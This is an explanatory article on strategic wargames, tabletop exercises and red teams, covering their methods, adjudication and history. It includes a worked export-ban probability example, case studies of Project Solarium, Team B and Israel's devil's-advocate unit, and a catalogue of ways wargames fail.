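# Wargames, red teams and scenario exercises for technology competition: methods, failures and track record

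## What are wargames, tabletop exercises and red teams, and how is one run?

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or competition and then face the consequences. Armies have run wargames for two centuries, mostly to train officers. Governments and research institutes also run them to examine strategy, and the subject need not be a war: the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) lists natural disasters and economic cooperation among the things people game. Two neighbouring methods often serve the same sponsors. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario, often in a few hours and sometimes without an opposing team. A red team is a group with orders to challenge a plan, or to think as the opponent would. (In computing, red teams attack software or AI models to find weak points. The red teams that matter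 for strategy attack plans.)

Practitioners have never agreed on one definition of a wargame. Bae (2022), in *Forging Wargamers*, describes the debate as still heated and quotes a 2016 definition by Peter Perla, one of the field's leading figures, in which people make decisions in an artificial setting that represents a conflict and respond to the consequences. An official US military definition from 2006, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, required opposing forces and "rules, data, and procedures" but didn't mention players, so a computer simulation with no human participants would qualify. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) sets aside an older NATO definition because it also omits players, and adopts one in which players' decisions and events shape each other. NATO's own wargaming handbook lists players' decisions, feedback and friction from the game's mechanics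 as the three essential elements. Under the definitions that require players, a computer may work out who wins a battle, but people must make the decisions.

Blue is the sponsor's own side and Red is its opponent. The white cell runs the game and decides the results of players' actions. This is called adjudication, and it can rely on a rulebook, dice, a computer model or somebody's judgement. A scenario is a described sequence of possible events. Most games start from one, and some institutes publish scenarios as studies without anyone playing them. An inject is new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. A run is one complete play of a game, and the after-action report is the organisers' written account of what happened and what they conclude from it. The meanings of the colours vary. The UK Ministry of Defence uses white for diplomats and humanitarian organisations,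 orange for non-state armed groups, and black for organised crime, so readers of a British report need to check who "white" refers to.

### What each method is for

Officials commission these exercises to train people, explore a problem, test a plan, or produce evidence about how people decide. One exercise can serve two of these purposes, but usually not equally well. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to aim a game either at giving players decision-making experience or at giving the commander information. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats the advice, and its discussion of "moderation", or softening extreme results, shows why. In a training game, the white cell may sensibly rescue a team from a disastrous first hour, because officers who have already lost learn little from the rest of the game, but in a game that tests a plan, the same rescue can hide that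 the plan collapses after one piece of bad luck.

Testing a plan usually means playing part of it more than once. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of the field, describes defence organisations replaying a single plan, sometimes one that came out of a much larger game, to study the points where a human choice changes the course of events. It distinguishes these replays from the large games that test a whole force, including logistics and diplomacy. Exploratory games are looser. Schwabe's *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (1994) says that gaming is not a method for finding solutions, but that a good game improves understanding.

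Games run to produce evidence demand the most of their organisers, who need records good enough to compare one run with another. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (1990) describes a crisis game that Niblack and Kanter built at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to allow such comparisons. They wanted a system for recording play and a design that let them change key variables and run the game again. They noted that ordinary political-military games had neither. In a related technique, simulated interaction, people role-play the parties to a real conflict, and the researcher records the decision they reach as the forecast.

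Tabletop exercises suit training and early exploration because they cost little and need few rules. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), most teaching games are tabletop exercises rather than full wargames, though the line between the two is blurred. Selway (2025) puts the BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around talking", at the bottom of the scale. The seminar game is one step up. It is an argument among experts in which participants also make decisions and someone rules on the consequences. Rex Brynen of McGill University, quoted by the UK Ministry of Defence, insists that a structured discussion with no adversary and no consequences is not a game. Organisers use the term "tabletop exercise" for both games and discussions of this kind, so it helps to find out whether a participant's choice changed what happened next.

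A red team examines Blue's assumptions and may never take part in a game, unlike the Red players, or red cell, who play to win. The UK Ministry of Defence defines red teaming as the independent use of critical-thinking techniques to help someone reach a better decision or make a more robust product, and calls it a "sister" of wargaming. A red team can use a wargame as one of its tools, and a game's organisers can bring in a red team to make the game harder for Blue.

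### From Kriegsspiel to the Cold War

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s with Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"). Two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, developed it, and in 1824 the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, recommended it to the whole army. Players wrote orders, and an umpire moved blocks across a map, rolled dice and looked up the losses in tables. By the 1870s Prussian officers were complaining that the rules took too long to learn and restricted the umpire too much, and in 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the tables and relying on the umpire's experience. Other armies copied the Prussians, and wargaming reached a peak between the world wars and during the second, especially in Germany, Japan and the United States. Politics became a serious part of wargaming in the 1950s. At RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force,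 mathematicians and social scientists built rival "Cold War Games". The mathematicians' game had fixed rules and quantities, while in the social scientists' game regional specialists played governments more or less as they saw fit. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two, follows the social scientists' version to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), by Goldhamer and Speier, two of that version's creators, recommended such games for education, for testing strategies before they are used, and for identifying research problems. *Political Gaming* (1959), a US Army War College lecture, conceded that some people still found it odd for grown men to play them.

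### How organisers make a game

Every game needs a sponsor, the official under whose authority it runs, and the sponsor needs a question. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, advises sponsors in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that the breadth of the question determines the kind of answer. A game about how government agencies could handle a problem better will probably produce a list of topics for later study, while one about how an adversary will react to a single new technology may produce a testable hypothesis. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants the sponsor to state at the start how the results will be used in a decision.

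Newcomers tend to think of the scenario as the game. On the ministry's list of eleven design steps for an analytical game it comes sixth, after the designers have settled what they want to examine, which variables matter and what data they must capture. Its purpose is to put players in a position where they have to make the decision the sponsor is asking about. For a game on export controls, that means stating who makes which goods, who buys them, what the law allows and what has just happened to make the matter urgent. Organisers commonly prepare a list of injects as well. If the list is too full, the players end up walking through a story that somebody else has written. (Methods for writing scenarios are a subject in themselves.)

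Next, the organisers assign roles and decide what each side can see. In role-playing games, as Bartels describes them in an article on military education, everyone receives a common scene-setting paper, and each player also gets a sheet listing their role's objectives, capabilities and red lines (what it will not accept). These sheets largely take the place of a board game's rules. In an open game everyone sees everything, while in a closed game players learn only what their real counterparts would know. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit made officers playing escort commanders look at the plot through a restrictive screen, with the German submarines' tracks hidden. The choice of players also matters. For the fourth run of their game, in April 1956, RAND's social scientists brought in three senior State Department officers alongside their own specialists,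 and the 13 team members spent nearly all their working time on it for a month.

Play proceeds in moves. Each team confers and states what it will do, the white cell works out the results, and the next move starts from the new situation. A move can represent two minutes, as in the original Kriegsspiel, or several years. Between moves, players are given new events, called injects. The RAND social scientists had a committee for these, which they named "Nature". It supplied events outside any government's control, such as a famine, a riot, a technical breakthrough or the death of an important person. Herbert Goldhamer reasoned that without Nature, the game world would contain only what governments chose to do. He also wanted a slow pace so that players had time to dispute rulings and explain themselves, because he expected most of the value to come from those arguments.

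A careful team plays the game itself before running it for real. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a series of play tests to check the adjudication, the scenario and the note-taking, then a rehearsal, which should reveal no new problems.

Organisers can rarely fix poor data collection after a game. The ministry calls for a written plan of what to record and a log that participants can add to throughout, because by the last day they will have forgotten the first. For a strategic game, the record should include the decisions, the players' reasons, the options they rejected and the white cell's rulings. It should also be kept in a form that will remain usable. RAND's mathematicians recorded their two-week game of 1954 in full, but by the time a historian looked for the recordings, RAND no longer had a machine that could play them.

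Analysis starts during play and ends in the after-action report. The UK Ministry of Defence has the sponsor review whether the game had the right objectives and the game team review whether it met them. Under the ministry's guidance, one run can show that an outcome is plausible but not how probable it is. Analysts need more runs, perhaps with other players or starting conditions, to reach a firmer conclusion. Much can go wrong at each of these steps, and a separate literature covers the failures.

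### Rules, judgement and argument

Adjudication, the remaining step, gives the white cell most of its power. Under rigid adjudication, the result follows from rules and data that the organisers fix in advance. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire decides the result. The UK Ministry of Defence adds two intermediate forms, semi-rigid, in which the umpire may overrule the result the rules give, and consensual, in which players and umpires agree on what would happen. Rigid rules can produce the same result every time or call for dice rolls, so CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* treats the role of chance and the amount of referee input as separate dimensions.

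RAND's two Cold War Games show the extremes. The mathematicians reduced nineteen countries to quantities such as crop yields and military forces, and Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts to help set up the model and then keep their intuition out of it. A table with three entries set the damage from a hydrogen bomb attack. Under the first entry, if the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before, the attack destroyed 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. The social scientists had no such tables, and their referees could refuse a move only if it was out of keeping with that nation's past decisions or relied on weapons it did not possess.

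In one run of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the final run ended in atomic war after about two simulated years. In four runs of the social scientists' game, nobody used a nuclear weapon. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this restraint to realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did. One participant, W. P. Davison, similarly recalled that people who advocated bold policies in print became cautious when they played. But the two games also differed in their players, pace and secrecy (the mathematicians left every board in plain view), so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rules. The contrast does illustrate the social scientists' main objection, which was that the mathematicians' game still relied on judgement but hid it in the numbers, where players could not dispute it.

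Anyone can inspect rigid rules, and two white cells that apply them will reach the same result or at least the same odds. Such rules work best for things that have been measured, such as the accuracy of a missile. They work badly when a player tries something the designer didn't anticipate, which happens most of the time in politics. Free adjudication is quick and can handle unexpected moves, but it depends heavily on one person's view of the world. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", and worries most about games whose whole purpose is to learn what the players believe. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, France's joint doctrine centre, recommends rigid simulation for testing a concept or doctrine, and role-play, seminars or matrix games for studying decision-making and cooperation.

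Matrix games are meant to keep the umpire's flexibility while making the reasoning visible. Chris Engle, an American game designer, worked out the idea in 1988. A player states an action, its intended result, and reasons why it would succeed. Other players may offer counter-arguments. The white cell weighs the arguments and sets the odds, and a dice roll determines whether the action succeeds. *Free Engle Matrix Games* describes a common form in which the player must give exactly three reasons. The shortest version of the rules omits this weighing. Anyone who dislikes a proposed event can demand a roll of two dice. A total of seven or more makes the event happen, and a lower total rules it out for the rest of the game. Seven or more comes up in 21 of the 36 possible throws, so every contested event in that version has a 58.3% chance of happening, however strong the case for it.

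In the fuller version, someone must turn an argument into a probability. Mouat (2025), who commands the UK's defence wargaming school, gives practical advice on this in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*. When an expert says something is "definite" or "impossible", the umpire should ask for a percentage, because English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. He also advises the umpire to decide beforehand what success and failure would look like, since a plan can fail in an ordinary way or disastrously. He accepts that some games are better without dice, which can distract from the leaders' decisions that the game is meant to examine. His list of adjudication methods also includes "Senior Officer Present".

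### An invented example: the export ban

In this invented case, Blue wants to stop the sale of advanced chips to Red. Three allied governments make equipment that Red could use to replace what it loses, so the ban works only if all three join. Blue must approach them one at a time.

The organisers run it as a matrix game. Blue argues that the first ally will agree because it depends on Blue for its defence, because Blue will compensate its manufacturers, and because its own intelligence service is already worried about Red. The Red player replies that Red will cut off the ally's supply of a vital mineral. The white cell finds Blue's case somewhat the stronger and sets the chance at 60%. On a ten-sided die, one to six means yes. It gives the second and third allies the same odds, and the chance that the ban succeeds is

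0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Now suppose that a different white cell hears the same arguments, takes the mineral threat more seriously, and sets the probability of each step at 40%. The ban then succeeds 6.4% of the time, even though Blue and Red played the same way. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much over how a foreign cabinet will vote, and the difference makes the ban more than three times as likely to succeed under one white cell as under the other.

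The definition of success matters at least as much. The table assumes that Blue asks all three allies and that the white cell rules on each request separately.

| Chance that each ally agrees | Ban needs all three | Ban needs any two |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4% | 35.2% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 89.6% |

A white cell can also change the result while keeping the odds at 60%, by choosing how many times to roll. If it rolls once for whether the allies agree, the ban succeeds 60% of the time. If it rolls separately for three allies, all of whom must agree, multiplying the odds cuts that to 21.6%. Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance that an ally agrees given that the earlier ones have. If the white cell thinks each agreement makes the next more likely, and sets the odds at 60%, 75% and 85%, the ban succeeds about 38% of the time.

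Someone who learns only how the game ended cannot see any of this. A single run ends in failure 78.4% of the time at 60% a step and 93.6% of the time at 40%. Even five failures in a row would not show which white cell was in charge, since they happen about 30% of the time at the higher odds and 72% at the lower. If the after-action report gives the odds and the arguments behind them, a reader can substitute other numbers and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the white cell had used free judgement and just announced that the third ally refused, the reader would have no number to change.

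### Four kinds of policy game

How much this matters depends on what the sponsor wants from the game. In 2020 Bartels sorted the games that inform policy into four kinds, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* summarises them. Any of the four could be about the export ban.

A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop. Here the organisers would invite trade officials, chip engineers and diplomats, and listen to what they argued about. They would end up with a description of the problem, which might include something nobody in Blue's government had thought about until Red mentioned it, such as the mineral. That discovery hardly depends on whether the white cell said 60% or 40%, although a ruling that ends the game early may prevent further discoveries.

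An alternative conditions game compares decisions made under different circumstances. The organisers might run the ban scenario several times with Red's threat announced at the start and several times without it, to see whether the threat leads Blue to offer its allies more. Niblack and Kanter's rerunnable crisis game was of this kind. The white cell has to apply the same standards in both sets of runs, or the comparison will reflect differences in umpiring as well as in the players' decisions.

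In an innovation game, players look for options outside the usual repertoire. Blue's players might find that they could do without the third ally by buying up its factory's output. A single afternoon of play seldom produces many such ideas. Bartels attributes the inventiveness of the US Naval War College's games between the wars to years of repetition with changes to the scenario, roles and rules, and to a permanent staff who studied the results between runs. If the white cell gives every unfamiliar idea poor odds, players will learn to stop proposing them.

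In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what players do against a standard. They might define success as a ban that all three allies join within a year, then see whether Blue's plan achieves it. The white cell's odds directly affect the verdict. If the sponsor has decided to drop any plan with less than a one-in-five chance of success, the ban passes if the white cell gives each step a 60% chance and fails if it gives each step 40%.

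## How do governments set up red teams against their own strategies, and do they help?

A government can test its own strategy by making the planners follow a checking routine or, at greater expense, by giving the plan to people who had no part in it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) covers both. Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) examines the practice in armies, intelligence agencies and companies. It draws on 17 case studies and more than 200 interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Zenko was a fellow. The Publishers Weekly review lists his three kinds of red teaming as simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses. Red teams that work on strategy mostly do alternative analysis.

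### The techniques

In a key-assumptions check, reviewers go through a written description of the plan and mark the stated assumptions, then look for unstated ones. The ministry advises looking for phrases such as "typically", "experience has shown" and "would have to", which often signal hidden assumptions. For each assumption, the reviewers ask how valid it is and what happens to the plan if it is false. In a longer version, meant for a separate red team, they also ask whether the assumption used to be true and no longer is, then rate it as supported, caveated or unsupported. Suppose the plan for the export ban in the previous section includes the claim that the first ally "would have to" agree because it depends on Blue for its defence. That claim assumes Blue would withdraw its protection over a trade dispute, which few people in Blue's government would rate as supported.

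In devil's advocacy, one person argues that a finished plan will fail and explains why. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The ministry recommends choosing a team member who had little to do with writing the plan, and rotating the job. It also warns against treating the exercise as a formality, because a weak challenge gives a plan undeserved credibility.

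A premortem starts by assuming that the plan has failed spectacularly. The team defines what failure looks like, lists the immediate causes (the ministry suggests two to six), and traces each one back to a decision the planners made. For the export ban, failure might mean that Red is still buying the equipment a year later. The immediate cause is that the third ally kept selling. It did so because Red had cut off its mineral supply and it had no stockpile. It had no stockpile because Blue's plan offered money only after the ban took effect, which Blue can still change.

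Competing teams cost far more. The sponsor gives every team the same evidence and may assign each one a different strategy to defend, or ask a second team to draw its own conclusions from data the first has already interpreted. Either way, the decision-maker hears the disagreement directly, before a committee negotiates a single text.

A red cell thinks as the adversary would, and is meant to prevent mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side reasons as we do. The ministry gives the example of Pearl Harbor, where American officials knew that Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war, and concluded that Japan wouldn't attack. It wants a small group of specialists in the adversary's politics, economy, culture and forces, with no other duties and ideally in a separate location, so that they don't learn what their own side intends. They try to explain the adversary's behaviour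 by its attitude to the issue, and that attitude by its circumstances, beliefs, motives and values. A standing red cell stays together between crises, so its knowledge accumulates. The cell also needs freedom to act on what it knows. The organisers of the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 restricted that freedom.

### What the experiments measured

Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Devil's advocacy produced better decisions than the usual comparison, an "expert approach" in which an adviser makes a recommendation and nobody criticises it. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which a second plan, built on opposite assumptions, competes with the first. Many participants were students working on business problems, so the results may not carry over to a cabinet,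 which has more at stake and more reason to resent the critic.

Even students disliked the conflict that both methods create. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared the methods with ordinary consensus-seeking. Judges rated the consensus groups' recommendations lower, but members of those groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

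Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of assigned devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the case they were arguing, and one known to believe it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. The result for the third kind is a problem for governments because it suggests that assigning the role weakens the challenge even when the advocate agrees with it. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that an assigned advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Both experiments measured the ideas people came up with, and neither tested whether a real strategy would have turned out better.

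The premortem's scientific reputation rests largely on *Back to the Future* (1989), by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. The researchers asked people to explain events described as past or future, and as certain or merely possible, then counted and classified the reasons they gave. People gave more reasons when they took the outcome as certain, and whether it lay in the past or the future made little difference by itself. That supports telling a team "the plan has failed" rather than "the plan might fail". The study didn't measure whether the reasons were correct, although Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that it had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify correctly the reasons for future outcomes. A longer list may well contain the true cause more often, but it may also just contain more false ones.

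### Project Solarium, 1953

President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceived Project Solarium in the White House solarium. Three task forces then spent six weeks working in the basement of the National War College, as Hudson (2023) recounts in *Solarium at 70*. George Kennan, who had formulated the policy of containing the Soviet Union, led the team that argued for continuing it. Another team argued for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if the Soviets crossed it. The third argued for rolling back Soviet gains, including through covert and military action.

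The plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* called for extensive preparation. All three teams would hear briefings from the military chiefs, the CIA and the State Department, write up their cases, and present drafts twice to a panel of critics. They would also meet often to exchange ideas. As a cover story, the organisers proposed saying that the visitors were reviewing national security education.

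On 16 July the teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials. He said he had never attended a better or more persuasively presented staff job. He thought the similarities mattered more than the differences and asked the teams to combine their best features into one policy, but they wouldn't. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), they disagreed even about what the Russians wanted, and said they could manage only a "watered-down position". The president "seemed very put out". The episode is decent evidence that the design had worked, because the teams had not drifted into agreement after six weeks of shared briefings and meetings.

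The council's staff had to combine the proposals instead. The policy that the National Security Council adopted that October lists a Solarium memorandum among its references. It kept containment, but Eisenhower wanted a less expensive version, so it relied more on nuclear weapons, which cost less than conventional forces. Kennan's team had seen no cheap way to carry out containment. Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council* summarizes the team's programme as costing about $40 billion a year or somewhat more, with taxes at existing levels or higher.

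Historians disagree about how much Solarium influenced Eisenhower. Hudson shows that officials hardly mentioned it again during his presidency, that its papers stayed secret for more than 30 years, and that its fame grew as scholars came to think more highly of him. Among the historians Hudson surveys, Hal Brands thinks the president basically knew what he wanted and used the teams to stress-test it, while Melvyn Leffler points out that nobody had to argue for détente. We can't know whether the exercise identified the best strategy, because nobody tried the other two. Starting in 2019, a congressional commission on cyber security copied the three-team format, and in 2022 analysts proposed a version for China with teams for defeating it, decoupling from it and managing the competition. As of 2023, Hudson knew of no president who had run another such exercise.

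### Team B, 1976

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates were underrating Soviet missile programmes. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, persuaded the board to wait, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three B teams with access to the government analysts' data. Two studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, whom the planners of Solarium had proposed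 for Kennan's team.

Pipes's team concluded that the Soviet Union meant to surpass the United States and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. It accused the estimators of using American ideas about deterrence to explain Soviet weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends that critique. It says the estimators' faults included looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and argues that some of those faults persist in American assessments of adversaries.

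The Senate committee approved of outside review but criticized how the board and the agencies had run this one. Board members had helped choose the teams, and the committee found that the make-up of Pipes's team had determined its conclusions in advance. The agencies then sent fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate opponents. Pipes's team spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one, as it was supposed to, and somebody leaked the affair to the press. The reviews by the two technical teams went better, and the two sides had a real exchange of views.

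Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team appointed to find out why the estimates had gone wrong would naturally consist of people who thought the estimates were wrong. This is a good defence of one-sided criticism, but it is weaker once officials and newspapers treat the criticism as a rival estimate, because an estimate needs to weigh the evidence on both sides.

The committee declined to say who was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sympathised with Team B, objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He had a point, but evidence from Soviet archives has since contradicted Team B. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the archives to show that American estimates had substantially overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviet force could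 not have carried out a successful first strike, and the data strongly suggest that Moscow never tried to acquire that ability. The official estimates had therefore already overstated the threat, and Team B wanted them to go further. One of the well-conducted technical teams had dealt with missile accuracy, so a good process did not guarantee a correct estimate. Anne Hessing Cahn, in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), found that the Soviet Union had 235 Backfire bombers in early 1984, when Team B had expected perhaps 500.

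Team B was partly right. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* presents a 1995 study in which former Soviet officials described preparing to fight a nuclear war. Pipes's team had inferred from the preparations that Soviet leaders believed they could win, but the study found that those leaders understood such a war would be a catastrophe.

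Team B was influential despite this. The committee rejected a press claim that the team had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees", but Moynihan wrote in early 1978 that the team's view of Soviet intentions had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year.

### Israel's devil's advocates

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught it unprepared. (The British handbook wrongly names the attackers as Egypt and Jordan.) The following year, on the advice of a commission of inquiry, Israeli military intelligence created a department to contradict other branches' assessments, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true".

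Before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, killing at least 1,195 people, most of the Israeli leadership believed that it was deterred. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the unit's head challenged this belief four times in the three weeks before the attack. He sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

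This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had every reason to make his warnings sound as clear as possible. Still, he gave dates and said the papers had circulated widely, claims that would have been risky to invent. His reported argument was about Hamas's motives and timing, and it gave commanders little information about where or how Hamas would attack.

Commanders may also have discounted him because of his job. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack in a given month is 1%. An ordinary analyst warns in 60% of the months when an attack is coming and 5% of the others, so a warning raises the probability to about 11%. A devil's advocate, whose job is to disagree, warns in 90% of the months when an attack is coming and 80% of the others, so his warning raises it only to 1.1%. Because his objection alone is almost worthless as a signal,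 readers have to examine his reasons, which busy people often fail to do.

Sincere dissent fared no better, however. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes an email from Sergeant "V" of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warning senior officers in late September or early October that the Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Bar (2024), in *7 October*, notes that two weeks before the attack the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a letter telling the unit that the error of 1973 could recur.

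### Independence and access

People usually worry that a detached red team will be ignored and an embedded one will learn to conform. The UK Ministry of Defence's lists of advantages and drawbacks reflect only the first concern. Outsiders have no stake in the plan, but the planners may resent them or dismiss them as ignorant, and an unscrupulous sponsor can use them for "hatchet jobs". In the list of Zenko's best practices in ASIS International's *Book Review* (2020), the first is that "the boss must buy in". The second addresses both concerns by calling for a team that is "outside and objective, while inside and aware".

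The three cases fit his order better than they fit the usual worry. Israel's unit sat inside military intelligence, had direct access to its head and did not conform, yet it failed to change the prevailing view. Team B came from outside and had great influence because powerful people already wanted its answer. It was independent of the analysts it criticised but not of the board that had helped to pick it. In Solarium, the president asked for the argument and sat through it. Three famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking who chose the red team and what that person hoped to hear. The ministry argues that red teaming could have improved Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. But its handbook describes officials pressing the intelligence agencies for evidence of banned weapons, and a red team working for those officials would have faced the same pressure.

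The third edition of the British handbook, published in 2021, shifts the emphasis from formal red teams to a "red team mindset", in which planners apply quick versions of the techniques to their own daily work. The ministry made this change because separate teams take time to form and use up scarce staff. The UK Resilience Academy, in a notice also titled *Red Teaming Handbook*, promotes the handbook to civilian as well as military readers and expects it to interest all government departments. In Israel, the army published its internal review of the 2023 failure in February 2025. A 2025 Hoover Institution paper considers which organisation should be responsible for warning Israel's leaders of war.

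The British approach gives critics access because they are already in the room, but it sacrifices most of their independence. The handbook recommends some protections, such as having everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, with the most senior people last. But it also says that playing devil's advocate against one's own plan takes "some tricky mental gymnastics".

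## How do wargames go wrong?

In about 2003 Robert Rubel, who headed research and analysis in the US Naval War College's gaming department, wrote an essay on how the armed forces misuse wargames. Six other designers, from the college and from CNA, a research institute that advises the Navy, helped him expand it into a catalogue of failures. The catalogue, *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), divides a game into ten elements and lists how each can fail. It calls a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and calls anything that prevents this a pathology. Under this narrow definition, a game that a sponsor runs to win support for a doctrine is healthy if support rises, even if the doctrine is bad. The catalogue also began with failures that its compilers happened to remember, and it doesn't estimate how common each one is.

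### Asking the wrong question

Sponsors often state their objectives vaguely, and sometimes no game could meet those objectives. In other cases, designers leave out what the sponsor wanted to learn about when they simplify the game. Worse, someone may have built the game, perhaps without noticing, to reach a particular ending, so the game will stop working if a player seriously tries to win. The remedy is for designers to talk with the sponsor at length before design starts, to find out what the sponsor wants to learn, whether a game can teach it, and what other aims the sponsor has but would rather not put in writing.

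Without that conversation, a game tends to turn into a BOGSAT. Rubel spots one by checking whether the write-up describes only what people said, rather than plans, battles and decisions. If so, the event can't support a sentence beginning "The game demonstrated". Clearer objectives fix some BOGSATs. Others happen because the sponsor wants control, so the staff work out the results beforehand and hand-picked guests discuss them. Rubel doubted that anyone could fix these while procurement budgets and careers were at stake. He proposed a "wargaming inspector general", set up by the Defense Department or, if it couldn't manage that, by Congress.

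### Building a misleading world

A scenario can leave out facts that a real decision-maker would have, or include facts they couldn't know, so designers need to fit the information to each role. It may end before the results of a decision appear, or cover so much that players have no time to think. It can also exclude realistic options for no good reason. If the organisers of the export-ban game forbade Blue to compensate its allies' manufacturers, they would learn how allies respond to a worse offer than Blue would really make. Designers may also fail to mention goals they think are obvious. A team ordered to defeat one country may start a war with a bigger one to do it, if nobody has told the team that this counts as losing. Designers should put the political limits in writing and check that players understand them.

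The game's figures, which the catalogue calls its database, can be wrong or hard to look up, or players may not believe them. Weuve and colleagues suggest giving players the range of possible results and some idea of the odds. Players who know that an attack fails one time in five will put a failure down to bad luck, when they might otherwise suspect the white cell of plotting against them.

Computer models fail in a similar way, and when nobody can see inside them, players can stop believing the results while the white cell believes them too readily. Rubel recalled a student game in which RAND's Strategic Assessment System worked out the battles, and the officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining. The staff eventually found that the program gave those aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Programmers had written that part before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came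 into use, and no update had changed it. A sound model can also be reused in the wrong game, as when a crude model of air combat that was good enough for a game about supplies is used in a game about air combat. Designers should document each model's assumptions and train the white cell to recognise when a model is failing.

A wargame's rules can have gaps, be too complicated to use, or bore people. They can also have loopholes. One naval officer playing a computerised training game, NAVTAG, left his radars off until he saw the clock switch from two-minute turns to thirty-second ones. He knew from the change that missiles were on the way, a warning no real ship would get, so he turned the radars on and shot the missiles down. Play-testing with a few people determined to cheat is the obvious way to find such loopholes.

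A game's equipment can also mislead. A local computer network may stand in for a worldwide one and work much better than the real one would. In one large game that Rubel described, the umpires fell behind, and some enemy units stayed on the shared electronic map after Blue had destroyed them. Blue's commanders noticed and stopped trusting the map altogether. An analyst who didn't know the cause could easily have reported that commanders distrust shared maps in general. The only remedy Rubel offered was to have experienced observers notice such accidents and report them honestly.

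### Choosing and handling people

Designers may leave out an important role or give it to someone who can't fill it. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador could reasonably play the US president in a game about reorganising NATO, but a junior naval officer probably couldn't. People who play far above their own rank drift back to the level they know, so a former ship commander playing the president starts moving ships. Designers can compensate with "synthetic experience", which is information and options that guide the player through an unfamiliar job. Players also need time to learn any weapon or procedure that is new to them, or the game's results will reflect their confusion.

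Players make mischief when they are bored or think their choices make no difference. The umpires, known as the white cell, often make commanders feel that their choices don't matter by telling them how much of a force is gone but not why. The explanation is missing because the umpires ran out of time, or relied on professional judgement and couldn't have explained the losses anyway. Rubel insisted that this has nothing to do with the fog of war. He wanted designers to work out in advance what each player needs to know and make the umpires supply it.

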